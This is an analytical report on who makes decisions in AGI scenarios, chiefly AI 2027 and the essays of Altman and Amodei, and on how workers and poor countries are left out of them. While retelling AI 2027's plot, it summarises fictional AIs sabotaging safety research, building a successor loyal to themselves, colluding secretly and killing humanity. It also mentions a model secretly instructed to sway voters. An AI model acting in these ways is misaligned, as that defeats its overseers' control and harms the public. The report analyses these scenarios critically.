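# Workers, Civil Society and the Global South in AGI Scenarios

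## AGI scenarios and the actors in them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. An AGI scenario is a dated or step-by-step account of how AGI might arrive and what would follow. Forecasters, company heads, financial analysts and government planners have written them. They range from accounts of a few pages to month-by-month narratives that span years.

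In most AGI scenarios, a few AI companies and the governments of the United States and China make the choices that matter. Workers lose their jobs, poor countries receive new medicines and campaigners hold a protest, but these groups get little further mention, and some scenarios omit them entirely. A reader might object that events would not go that way, or that it is wrong to imagine the future of several billion people without giving them a role in it. To assess either objection, we first need to know what a scenario claims.

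### Stories and probabilities

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome by any route, such as a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2035. A scenario describes one route, step by step. The probability of a scenario with steps A, B and C is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so each uncertain step lowers it. A scenario with five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has about a one in three chance of happening as described.

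Extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. Writers therefore have a good reason to include few actors, because adding a strike lowers the probability of that exact scenario, even if strikes in general are probable. But if a scenario's dates hold only when nobody strikes, a writer who leaves strikes out has still assumed that none happen.

A scenario does, however, give the reader an account of causes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A scenario at least shows where somebody might have acted differently. Defenders of scenarios add that they force critics to name the step they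 find implausible. Sceptics answer that, as in the arithmetic above, a series of plausible steps can make an implausible whole.

The review describes four main methods of forecasting AGI. Surveys collect researchers' estimates of when AGI will arrive. Crowd platforms and prediction markets pool the judgements of many forecasters. Compute-centric models estimate how much computing power AGI would need and project when developers will have it. Trend extrapolation extends measured trends, such as the growth in training computation. Spending by the big technology firms is a further, indirect signal. The review treats scenarios as a complement to these methods and gives them the least scrutiny, with three paragraphs in an appendix. Yet it relies on them in its first recommendation, that policymakers use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan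 without first agreeing on its probability.

The review warrants some caution. Language models did most of the drafting, with researchers directing and checking them, and Sarma and colleagues say it is not a systematic review. They write mainly for decision-makers in the United States and leave the comparison of national strategies outside their scope.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds of the full automation of labour until 2116. Part of this 69-year gap comes from wording, because researchers give very different dates when questions are framed differently. But full automation also requires somebody to put the machines to work, and employers, unions, regulators and voters have a say in that. Scenarios set entirely inside the laboratory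 leave out this stage. Sarma and colleagues list labour opposition and public backlash among the things that could slow deployment.

### Four purposes

People write scenarios for at least four reasons, and a fair criticism of one kind can miss another entirely.

A **prediction** is a claim that events will go roughly as described. Of the well-known scenarios, AI 2027, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes closest to being one. A prediction can turn out wrong, and leaving out a group is a mistake if that group turns out to matter.

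A **warning** describes a future in order to prevent it. If the events never happen, the warning may have worked, so it is more useful to ask whether the danger had a real mechanism and whether anyone could have stopped it. A warning that leaves out the people best placed to raise the alarm or refuse to cooperate omits part of the remedy.

In a **recommendation**, the writer sets out a course for others to take. Its likelihood matters less than whether the actors could do their parts and whether the result would be worth having. Omissions matter more than they do in a prediction, because a writer who leaves Nigeria out of a recommended future is proposing that it should have no say, not just guessing that it will not affect the outcome.

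A scenario used as a **planning aid** does not have to be likely or desirable, because its purpose is to let an organisation rehearse. RAND staff ran war games of this kind in 2024, and participants' policy advice varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Planners who have never rehearsed a strike or a ban on mineral exports will be unprepared for the first one, even if it seemed improbable.

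Real scenarios mix these purposes, which can let a writer present the same text as a forecast while events keep to its dates and as only a warning once events fall behind.

### Workers, civil society and the Global South

*Workers* are people who live by selling their labour. They include office staff whose tasks AI might take over, builders and electricians who put up data centres, and miners who dig the metals for chips. They also include data workers, whom companies pay to label, write, record or moderate the material used to train AI models. Researchers at AI companies are harder to classify, because they earn wages but the outcome of some scenarios depends on what they do. They count as workers when they put pressure on their employer as staff, by petition, refusal or resignation, and as part of the company when they carry out its plans.

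*Civil society* means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, campaigns, charities, churches and residents' associations. Unions therefore fall under both workers and civil society. The *Global South* means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It overlaps with the other two categories, so a content moderator in Nairobi who joins a union belongs to all three.

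This report treats China separately from the Global South unless otherwise noted. China's government calls it a developing country, and there is an argument for including it based on its history and income. But AGI scenarios usually present China as the rival of the United States, with its own leading AI companies, spies and army. If China counted as part of the Global South, any scenario in which China races the United States would seem to give the Global South a leading role, even if it never mentioned India, Brazil or Kenya.

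### Four grades of actor

To compare scenarios it helps to have a fixed way of describing what each group does in them. The four grades below are this reference's own, and the scenario writers do not use them. Take this invented story:

> In 2029 the head of an American AI company assigns its newest model to design a successor. Electricians at the company's largest data centre go on strike, and the work starts four months late. The successor goes on sale, call centres in Manila close, and 300,000 people lose their jobs.

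| Grade | What it means | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | The actor's choice sends the story one way rather than another | The head of the company |
| Constraint | The actor does not decide, but forces, blocks or delays a decider's choice | The electricians |
| Affected population | Things happen to the group, and its response changes nothing | The call-centre staff |
| Absent | The story does not mention the group | The Philippine government, campaigners, all of Africa |

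An actor's grade depends on how much the story would change if the actor behaved differently. If the head of the company had refused, there would have been no successor and the story would not have happened. If the electricians had stayed at work, the same events would have happened four months earlier. Whether the call-centre staff rioted or went home quietly would make no difference to the story as written.

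A grade describes a group's role in the plot, not how much the group matters or suffers. The Manila staff lose the most but rank below the electricians. A constraint is also not always weaker than a decider. A four-year strike might end the project, though the company's board would still make the decision to cancel it.

Suppose the writer responds to a complaint that the story ignores religion by adding a fourth sentence, in which a church in Ohio prays for the unemployed. This enlarges the *cast* (who appears in the scenario) but doesn't change the *dynamics* (the causes that produce the sequence of events). Suppose instead that in the fourth sentence the Manila staff march until their government bars the product, and the company delays its next model to win the market back. This changes the dynamics, because both the marchers and the government have become constraints.

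The two additions differ in *leverage*, the power to change another actor's choice by withholding something it needs, such as labour, votes, permits, minerals or a market. The electricians have leverage because the data centre cannot open without them. The call-centre staff had it too, until the company could sell a substitute for their work. After that, striking achieves little and they must find something else to withhold, which in the amended story is access to the Philippine market.

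### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, offers another way to read scenarios. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009, in work on nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their first definition, which Nerlich (2015) quotes in a blog post, covered only national projects. It described imaginaries as shared pictures of social life and social order that are reflected in how a country designs and carries out its science and technology.

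Jasanoff later broadened the definition in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015), a collection of cases from Austrian nuclear power to the Indonesian internet. She redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of the kind of society that advances in science and technology can bring about, and that will support those advances in turn. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers on the concept, note that the change extended it from nations to corporations, social movements and professional societies.

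Under a strict reading of the definition, one writer's private hope becomes an imaginary only when other people share it and institutions back it with budgets, laws or company missions. A future in which AI kills everyone is not an imaginary, because nobody desires it. A single AGI scenario is therefore better understood as evidence of an imaginary, or as an attempt to establish one. Frightening stories still count as evidence. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, recommends studying dystopias as well as utopias, and gives *Frankenstein* as an example of fiction that became part of widely shared ideas about technology. A catastrophe scenario may also contain a desirable future in its happier branch, or in its assumption about who ought to have been in charge.

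The study of imaginaries examines whom a story about the future puts in charge and what spending it makes look sensible. This work can begin the day the story is published, whereas checking a forecast's accuracy requires waiting or testing its steps against evidence. According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, imagined futures help to justify new investment in science and technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) takes this approach to essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It asks how outsiders could contest the companies' vision and does not assess whether that vision is accurate.

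Forecasters have noticed a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up what they predict. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep, because any firm that missed it would fall behind its rivals. Sarma and colleagues see this mainly as a matter of coordination and shared error. Jasanoff's concept adds the question of who has the authority to set the schedule for everyone else.

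It is hard to find the imaginaries of people who do not write scenarios. Official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites, as *Methodological Pointers* concedes, and public controversies are often a better source for those of less powerful or less organised people. For AI, a strike demand or a residents' objection to a data centre can show as much about the futures people want as a polished narrative.

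### Forecasting error or unfairness

When a scenario leaves out workers or poor countries, there are two questions to ask, and they need different evidence.

The first question is whether the omission is a forecasting error. It is one if the missing group would have changed the events, which depends on leverage and timing. Much depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding people at all cognitive work. If takeoff happens within months and inside laboratories, most outsiders will learn of it too late to do anything. If useful AI has to spread through hospitals, ports and tax offices for twenty years first, a scenario without unions, courts or elections is probably wrong. Experts disagree about which to expect, so nobody can settle the question by counting who appears in a scenario.

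The second question is whether the omission is unfair or politically harmful. Answering it requires knowing who reads the scenario and what they do with it, and taking a view on what people are owed in decisions that affect them. Later events cannot settle this question the way they might settle a forecast.

A scenario can be an accurate forecast and still harm the people it leaves out. A scenario with a six-week takeoff in which garment workers in Dhaka have no influence may be accurate, but if an international fund uses it to decide whom to compensate, leaving those workers out harms them. A scenario can also be badly wrong without harming those it omits. If it overlooks a mining country's plan to halt exports of a metal that chipmakers need, the country loses nothing and might even prefer that its plan go unnoticed.

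Errors in a scenario can also cause harm. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how biased assumptions about which AI systems are feasible produce unrealistic scenarios, which then distort present decisions about what to promote and what to prevent. However, a harmful scenario is not necessarily wrong. A critic who shows that a scenario flatters its writer's employer has given readers a reason to check its predicted dates, but has not shown that they are wrong.

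## AI 2027 and who makes its decisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company that automates its own research and, before the end of 2027, has AI far better than people at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills almost everybody in 2030, and in the other, a small number of people keep control of it.

According to the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 after a dramatic split. He then founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel to his 2021 forecast. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the others' material to make it more fun to read.

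The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and many times threw out the result and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The web edition gives the goal as "predictive accuracy" and adds that it is not recommending anything. *AI 2027* also aims to start a conversation about how to reach better futures, which is closer to a warning, but it is primarily a prediction, and it seems fair to judge it by its accuracy.

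In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays one actor in an imagined crisis. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of an exercise that used AI 2027's timeline after the scenario came out. The roughly dozen participants included people playing the US President, his chief of staff, and a rogue AI, and one man who played the entire AI safety community. A union or the government of Brazil can affect such an exercise only if someone plays it. How well the 25 earlier exercises tested the scenario's choice of actors, rather than the actions those actors take, therefore depends on which actors were played.

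### The plot

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain stands in for whichever American firm leads the field, and DeepCent for its Chinese rival. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to speed up work on the next. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, but DeepCent has fewer chips and stays about two months behind. Agent-3 overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, and Agent-4 the best AI researchers by September. By December OpenBrain has superintelligence. AI 2027 tracks progress by these milestones and does not rely on a definition of AGI, though OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI.

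In September OpenBrain's researchers, with help from older models, find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety research. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning training has given it goals its makers did not intend. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model.

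If they keep using Agent-4 (the "race" ending), Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. A joint successor replaces both AIs, covers much of the planet in factories, and then wipes out humanity with biological weapons. If they stop (the "slowdown" ending), OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, but regains it after the government gives it most of its American rivals' chips. It then builds superintelligence that does what its owners want, and the United States and China accept a treaty that their AIs negotiated.

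### Who decides

The story splits at the October vote. The table gives the choices that turn the plot before and after it.

| When | Choice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research | OpenBrain's leaders |
| Mid-2026 | China pools its AI research under DeepCent | The General Secretary, after pressure from hawks in the party |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use instead of releasing it | OpenBrain's leaders |
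| February 2027 | The United States does not nationalise OpenBrain | The President, deferring to advisers from the tech industry |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | The party leadership |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3 | OpenBrain's leaders |
| August 2027 | The United States tightens chip exports and lets Chinese overtures on arms control drop | The White House |
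| September 2027 | Agent-4 works towards a successor loyal to itself | Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | The government joins OpenBrain's management through an Oversight Committee | The White House |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps or stops using Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee, 6–4 in both endings |
| **Race ending** | | |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 gets more autonomy | The Oversight Committee |
| November 2027 | The United States refuses a pause treaty | The President, on the advice of OpenBrain's leaders |
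| 2028 | The military takes people out of the loop | Senior officers, on Agent-5's advice |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs merge their interests | The AIs |
| 2030 | The merged AI kills almost everyone | The merged AI |
| **Slowdown ending** | | |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain takes over its rivals' chips | The President, with the rival chiefs' consent |
| February 2028 | The United States tries to beat China outright | The President, after consulting the committee |
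| July 2028 | The two countries make a treaty | Their AIs, then both governments |
| About 2030 | China's government falls | The AIs, which had planned it for years |

OpenBrain's leaders, the White House, the Chinese leadership, some senior American officers and a few AIs make all of these choices. The Oversight Committee is hardly a separate decision-maker, since it brings together OpenBrain's leaders and the White House.

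Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do in early 2027. Ten people vote in October, and the scenario's endings differ because two of them vote differently in each.

Some of the people outside this circle are rich or powerful. In July the other American AI companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then OpenBrain has the President on its side. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute sees nothing. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop to stop the company. The scenario treats senators and billionaire rivals in much the same way as workers, which suggests that it does not overlook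 workers out of snobbery.

The human deciders soon lose their position too. By 2029 in the race ending, presidents and managers lead in appearance only, while the AIs run everything. On the four grades, everyone including the President is by then in the affected population, which workers had joined a couple of years earlier.

### Workers and the public

AI 2027 describes a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, as AI takes some jobs and creates others. In the next paragraph, the Department of Defense quietly starts contracting with OpenBrain. The protesters are an affected population, since their protest changes nothing in the story. A footnote to the October 2027 section lists more protests, alongside people falling in love with AIs and AIs claiming to be sentient, as examples of science fiction coming true.

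In January 2027, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. A footnote puts the cost at $4 billion a year, for about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. At $200,000 a year each, they are presumably skilled professionals. AI 2027 never mentions them again, so they too are graded as an affected population, but that grade hides the leverage they had. OpenBrain would have noticed if the recordings stopped arriving. Because it also trains on material that its own models produce, a walkout might have delayed the project by weeks rather than ended it, but nobody in the story tries one.

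By July, 25 per cent of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, a net approval of −35 per cent that slides towards −40 in August. The White House knows this and responds with job training and unemployment insurance, which *AI 2027* describes as meant to "placate the public". Then it returns to the arms race. The public is arguably a constraint because it obtains some federal spending, but it is better described as an affected population, since OpenBrain's plans and the government's support for them do not change.

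OpenBrain's own staff have more influence, though it shrinks each month. In May the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and people who worry about AI safety, the last group because they might talk to the press. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work. In September the remaining safety researchers ask OpenBrain to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders show interest but decide that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is too close behind.

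Then somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The leak has a bigger effect than anything else an outsider or dissenter does in the story. It causes a public backlash, subpoenas from Congress and a diplomatic row, and soon afterwards the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, without which there would be no vote. Constraint seems the right grade for the whistleblower, though decider is a close second, because officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power and might have stepped in a few weeks later anyway.

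The public backlash gets the same grade, though its influence is weaker and doesn't last as long. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators say their top priority is stopping it. In the race ending, the public loses this influence and becomes an affected population again. The committee votes to continue. In November the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he nods. By December the most powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5, which most of its users talk to for hours a day.

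In 2028, Agent-5 needs factories and, for a while, people to build them. Large numbers of displaced workers move into special economic zones, where the government waives the usual rules, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. These workers should have a lot of leverage. AI 2027 seems to partly recognise this, since its zones offer "eye-popping salaries and equity packages". But nobody organises, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, after which withholding labour would give the workers little leverage.

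AI 2027 attributes the calm to Agent-5, which manages the transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. That may be reasonable if Agent-5 is a political genius with booming tax revenues to spend. But in an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is hard to believe that a typical lobbyist could keep a whole displaced workforce happy.

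### The protest that works

In AI 2027, workers act together and get what they want only once, at OpenBrain. After the leak, the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after "intense employee protests". The scenario covers this episode in one sentence. The staff are a constraint because they block a decider's choice.

This is an odd victory for labour, because the chief executive the workers save then feigns neutrality before the Oversight Committee and proposes extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4 so that OpenBrain can continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee more or less adopts this proposal. The President's choice of replacement might have argued for the same thing, given how much the White House wants to beat China.

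It is also unclear what the staff threatened to withhold. By June most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful, although AI 2027 estimates that research would still slow by half without any humans. By September the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and about 50 times as fast. A strike in October would therefore have hurt OpenBrain far less than one in January. AI 2027 does not explain why the White House backed down. Perhaps officials feared more leaks, or more bad headlines in the middle of a scandal. But if staff whose labour has lost most of its value can still make a President back down, leverage in this story does not come only from being needed at work, and other groups might have some too.

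### The rest of the world

AI 2027, including its footnotes and appendices, mentions India, Africa and South America once each and never mentions "Latin America". The phrase "developing countries" appears once. These counts give a rough idea of how much attention other countries get. The text also mentions no labour unions or labour strikes.

Every mention of the Global South in AI 2027 treats it as an affected population, whether the effect is good or bad. In October 2027, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the United States carries on. The other mentions are all in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch the arms race uneasily and recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". In 2029, a universal basic income and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries.

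In the race ending, the special economic zones spread around the world in late 2029. AI 2027 says this is not a hard sell, since early investors are now trillionaires. But a zone needs land and a government willing to suspend its rules, so dozens of governments must have agreed, and the story does not name one of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that by 2029 the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that governments can no longer really refuse. That fits the rest of the plot, but it means that the one thing poorer countries have to bargain with, control over their land and rules, becomes important only after they have lost the power to bargain.

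AI 2027 treats Taiwan, which is rich and outside the Global South, similarly. Nobody there makes a decision, even though Taiwan has much more leverage. Its chipmaker TSMC supplies over 80 per cent of America's AI chips in August 2027. China considers a blockade or an invasion, and both powers move forces around the island.

To explain why American officials fear that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign adversary, AI 2027 describes in a footnote how Cortés escaped from Tenochtitlán, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival city-states, and destroyed the Aztec capital with mostly native armies. The choices of these local allies helped decide the outcome, but no country in AI 2027 other than the United States and China gets to make a choice of that kind.

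### The slowdown ending

Only the public's grade changes much in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 attributes the committee's vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" as well as its members' own fears of misalignment. The public backlash, which achieved nothing in the other ending, therefore helps save humanity. This makes the public a very important constraint.

The public keeps some of this influence into 2028. When the committee debates who may use its AI as a campaign adviser, it gives both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might leak. Its members also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee picked the next President itself. In July, the US and Chinese governments accept the treaty, partly because the public supports a deal with China.

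Voters have less say than this suggests, partly because public opinion is not much of a constraint on the people in charge once they can adjust it. In the spring of 2028 most voters want AI to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. In May OpenBrain releases a small version of its superintelligence, secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI. By September the Vice President, who had trailed badly in March, leads by five points. AI 2027 credits the treaty and greater openness for his recovery, but the chatbot may also have helped.

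Workers and campaigners gain no say in decisions. Activists talk about a basic income and open-source AI, and Congress sends payments to people who have lost their jobs. Recruits work shifts in the new factories while AIs watch them through cameras and tell them how to install each part. Outside safety researchers do become important, as OpenBrain brings in several dozen of them and later hundreds, but they help carry out the company's project.

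The most successful popular movement in either ending comes in about 2030, when pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup and then elections. The superintelligences on both sides had planned this for years, so even here ordinary people don't decide the outcome on their own. China's own AI sabotages the government's attempts at suppression, and drones assist the coup. Similar events follow in other countries, which then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but that the United States obviously controls.

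The term "civil society" also appears here, for the only time, when the narrator asks whether it should debate alternatives to a life of AI-provided luxury. Some people suggest asking the AI. In an appendix on who rules this future, AI 2027 calls it plausible that the committee keeps its power for good, but also that it gives that power up. In its account of how the committee might do so, the members, perhaps twenty people, fall out with each other, Congress gains influence from the split, and power may eventually return to the public.

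### The authors' defence

AI 2027 does not directly defend its choice of characters, but its footnote on Congress and the courts shows what the defense would be. An actor can stop OpenBrain only if it knows what is going on and can act within weeks, and according to AI 2027, the executive branch is basically the only one that qualifies in early 2027. A union that learns about Agent-4 from the newspaper in October, when OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week, meets neither condition. If AI 2027 is right about the speed and the secrecy, including more characters would have made the story less accurate.

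AI 2027 describes much of its scenario as guesswork and everything after 2026 as much less grounded than what comes before. The AI Futures Project says on its website that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". In an introduction reposted by a forum user named Manuel, Kokotajlo hopes only that the story will "rhyme with reality". According to a November 2025 note, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo has since recalled his own median as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

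This uncertainty weakens the case for the narrow cast as well as excusing it. In the story, AI goes from matching a good research engineer to beating everyone at everything in about a year, but AI 2027 considers it plausible that this could take up to five times as long. Congress, courts and unions are too slow for a one-year transition. Five years would include at least one presidential election and allow time for many lawsuits and strikes. The defence of the narrow cast is therefore strong for the scenario as written, but much weaker for the slower versions that AI 2027 also considers plausible.

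Their other reply is that neither ending is meant as advice. They prefer slowing down to racing but reject many of the choices in both branches, and they describe the slowdown as a way to muddle through with a lot of luck. They promised recommendations later, and the team has since written a plan, AI 2040: Plan A. This reply answers the charge that they want a committee of executives and officials to run the world, but it leaves open whether anyone else could have obstructed the committee.

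A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, responding to a post about testing policies against concrete scenarios, argued that scenarios also "instantiate authority": each one assumes who may decide, who can overrule whom, and who will comply without being forced to. The commenter wanted writers to model explicitly who can act, when, and what they would have to give up. This criticism applies to AI policy scenarios in general, and AI 2027 does better on it than most would. For example, it explains that the President can seize the rivals' chips only because their chiefs agree not to sue. It does not offer a comparable explanation of why the factory workers comply.

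Another commenter asked whom the team was trying to reach, and whether that included grassroots organisers. Kokotajlo replied that the first priority was to be correct, the second to explain the ideas clearly to a wide audience, and perhaps the third to target powerful groups. He added that other people were better suited to advocacy. That division of labour is sensible, but it concerns the scenario's readers rather than the people in it. A third reader, who works in hardware, objected that chips and robots will still be made one wafer lot and one prototype at a time, however fast the software improves. His objection was not about labour, but if he is right, the people who build the factories will keep their leverage for years longer than they do in the scenario.

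Who appears in the scenario matters beyond its readers, because the team also uses it to train people in a tabletop exercise. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, reports that over 200 people, including policymakers, have taken part. The exercise works as a planning aid for them, but they don't practise accounting for groups that have no role in it.

*AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and asked critics to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong. The AI Futures Project has also published its own variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, OpenBrain no longer dominates the American field, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The story adds two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and both are AI companies.

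## Poor countries as beneficiaries in the essays of Altman and Amodei

*AI 2027* mentions the end of poverty in developing countries in one line, as part of an ending it does not endorse. The heads of two leading AI companies had already presented a similar outcome as a goal. Sam Altman of OpenAI published a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in September 2024, and a month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a far longer description of what AI could do if everything went right. Both men are recommending a future at least as much as predicting one, so it matters whom they leave without a say in it.

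### Altman's essay

Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and names no poor country. He thinks superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his promise of "massive prosperity". He thinks this future will be so bright that nobody can do it justice by writing about it now.

Altman comes closest to discussing global poverty when he writes about the price of computing. He wants more chips and energy to make computing cheap, so that as many people as possible can use AI. He warns that if companies build too little infrastructure, AI will be scarce enough to fight wars over and will become "mostly a tool for rich people".

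OpenAI also needs AI to be cheap for its own business, though that doesn't make this remedy wrong. A clinic in Malawi would benefit from cheaper AI, but it also needs electricity, a phone signal and a nurse, and Altman does not discuss who would provide them. His essay does not mention poor countries by name, and at most includes their people in "everybody".

### Amodei's essay

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after it arrives, leaving aside when that will be. In biology he expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in that time.

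Amodei then asks who would benefit. He puts GDP per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones.

Amodei is most hopeful about health. Top-down campaigns eliminated smallpox and have nearly eliminated polio, and he thinks AI could plan such campaigns better than people do. Some inventions would also make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine given only once is simpler to distribute than a drug needed at every infection. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads by itself through a wild population, could wipe out malarial mosquitoes after one or a few releases. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He suggests aiming for developing countries to be healthier by then than rich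 countries are today.

Amodei is less sure about economic growth. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century, and he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that. New technology might add another 10 per cent by spreading on its own, as mobile phones did in Africa. He calls the resulting 20 per cent annual growth a "dream scenario" and says it would not happen by default. He also hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and technology that makes climate change cheaper to deal with.

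The actors in this part of Amodei's essay are AI developers, policymakers in rich countries, philanthropists and health charities. Governments of poor countries appear mainly as parties to be persuaded. Amodei asks how to get them to adopt AI economic advisers while respecting their self-determination, and expects some to be keen and others sceptical.

Amodei warns that corruption and weak institutions could defeat a good plan, that people could distrust good treatments, and that automation could make it harder for countries without much industry to develop. He also worries about an "opt-out problem", in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technology that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. He rules out coercion and suspects the problem will fade, because individuals tend to adopt useful technology in the end. He observes that the technologies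 that get held back are those that depend on collective political decisions, such as nuclear power. This is a good observation, but it should worry him more, because releasing a gene drive and handing monetary policy to an AI are also collective political decisions.

Later in the essay, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He doesn't say which countries would belong to the coalition. Attaching this condition to the benefits is hard to reconcile with his earlier section, where sharing them is a moral duty, because a duty to a sick child does not usually depend on her government's foreign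 policy. The condition also gives poor countries some leverage, since the coalition wants their support, but he does not consider what they might ask for in exchange.

### Amodei in 2026

By 2026 Amodei was focusing more on dangers. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written his latest essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to get policymakers, economists and national security professionals to act faster on risks such as bioterrorism and AI-powered dictatorship.

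In the same interview, Amodei was more pessimistic than in 2024 about what markets would do for poor countries, and more specific about what should happen there. He expected markets to bring new drugs to the rich world without much help, but called the developing world "the bigger worry" because markets there often do not function. He said Anthropic was working with philanthropists and groups that deliver medicine in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America, because this part "won't happen on its own".

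Patel then raised what I think is the hardest problem for the growth claim. Poor countries have caught up in the past because they had underused labour, and foreign capital and know-how came in to use it. If AI makes labour plentiful everywhere, that mechanism stops working. Patel asked whether the hope was then to rely on the charity of whoever got rich first.

Amodei answered that philanthropy should play a part but that growth is stronger when it comes from within. He wanted data centres in Africa, provided China did not own them, and AI-driven drug companies in the developing world, with local people founding the firms and supervising the models. These plans would make people in poor countries participants as well as recipients, but they only partly answer the objection. A finished data centre employs few people, and he described the supervising jobs as part of a transition, after which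 humans might have no role.

He also relaxed the 2024 bargain slightly. He told Patel that one could imagine selling cures to authoritarian countries while refusing them chips and data centres. Patients in a poor dictatorship would then get their medicine whether or not their government supported the coalition. In both years, however, someone other than the poor countries decides what to offer and to whom.

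### The growth claim

According to Amodei, growth of 20 per cent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in five to ten years. This can be checked with the formula ln R / ln(1 + g), which gives the number of years needed, where R is China's GDP per head divided by the region's and g is the region's annual growth rate of GDP per head.

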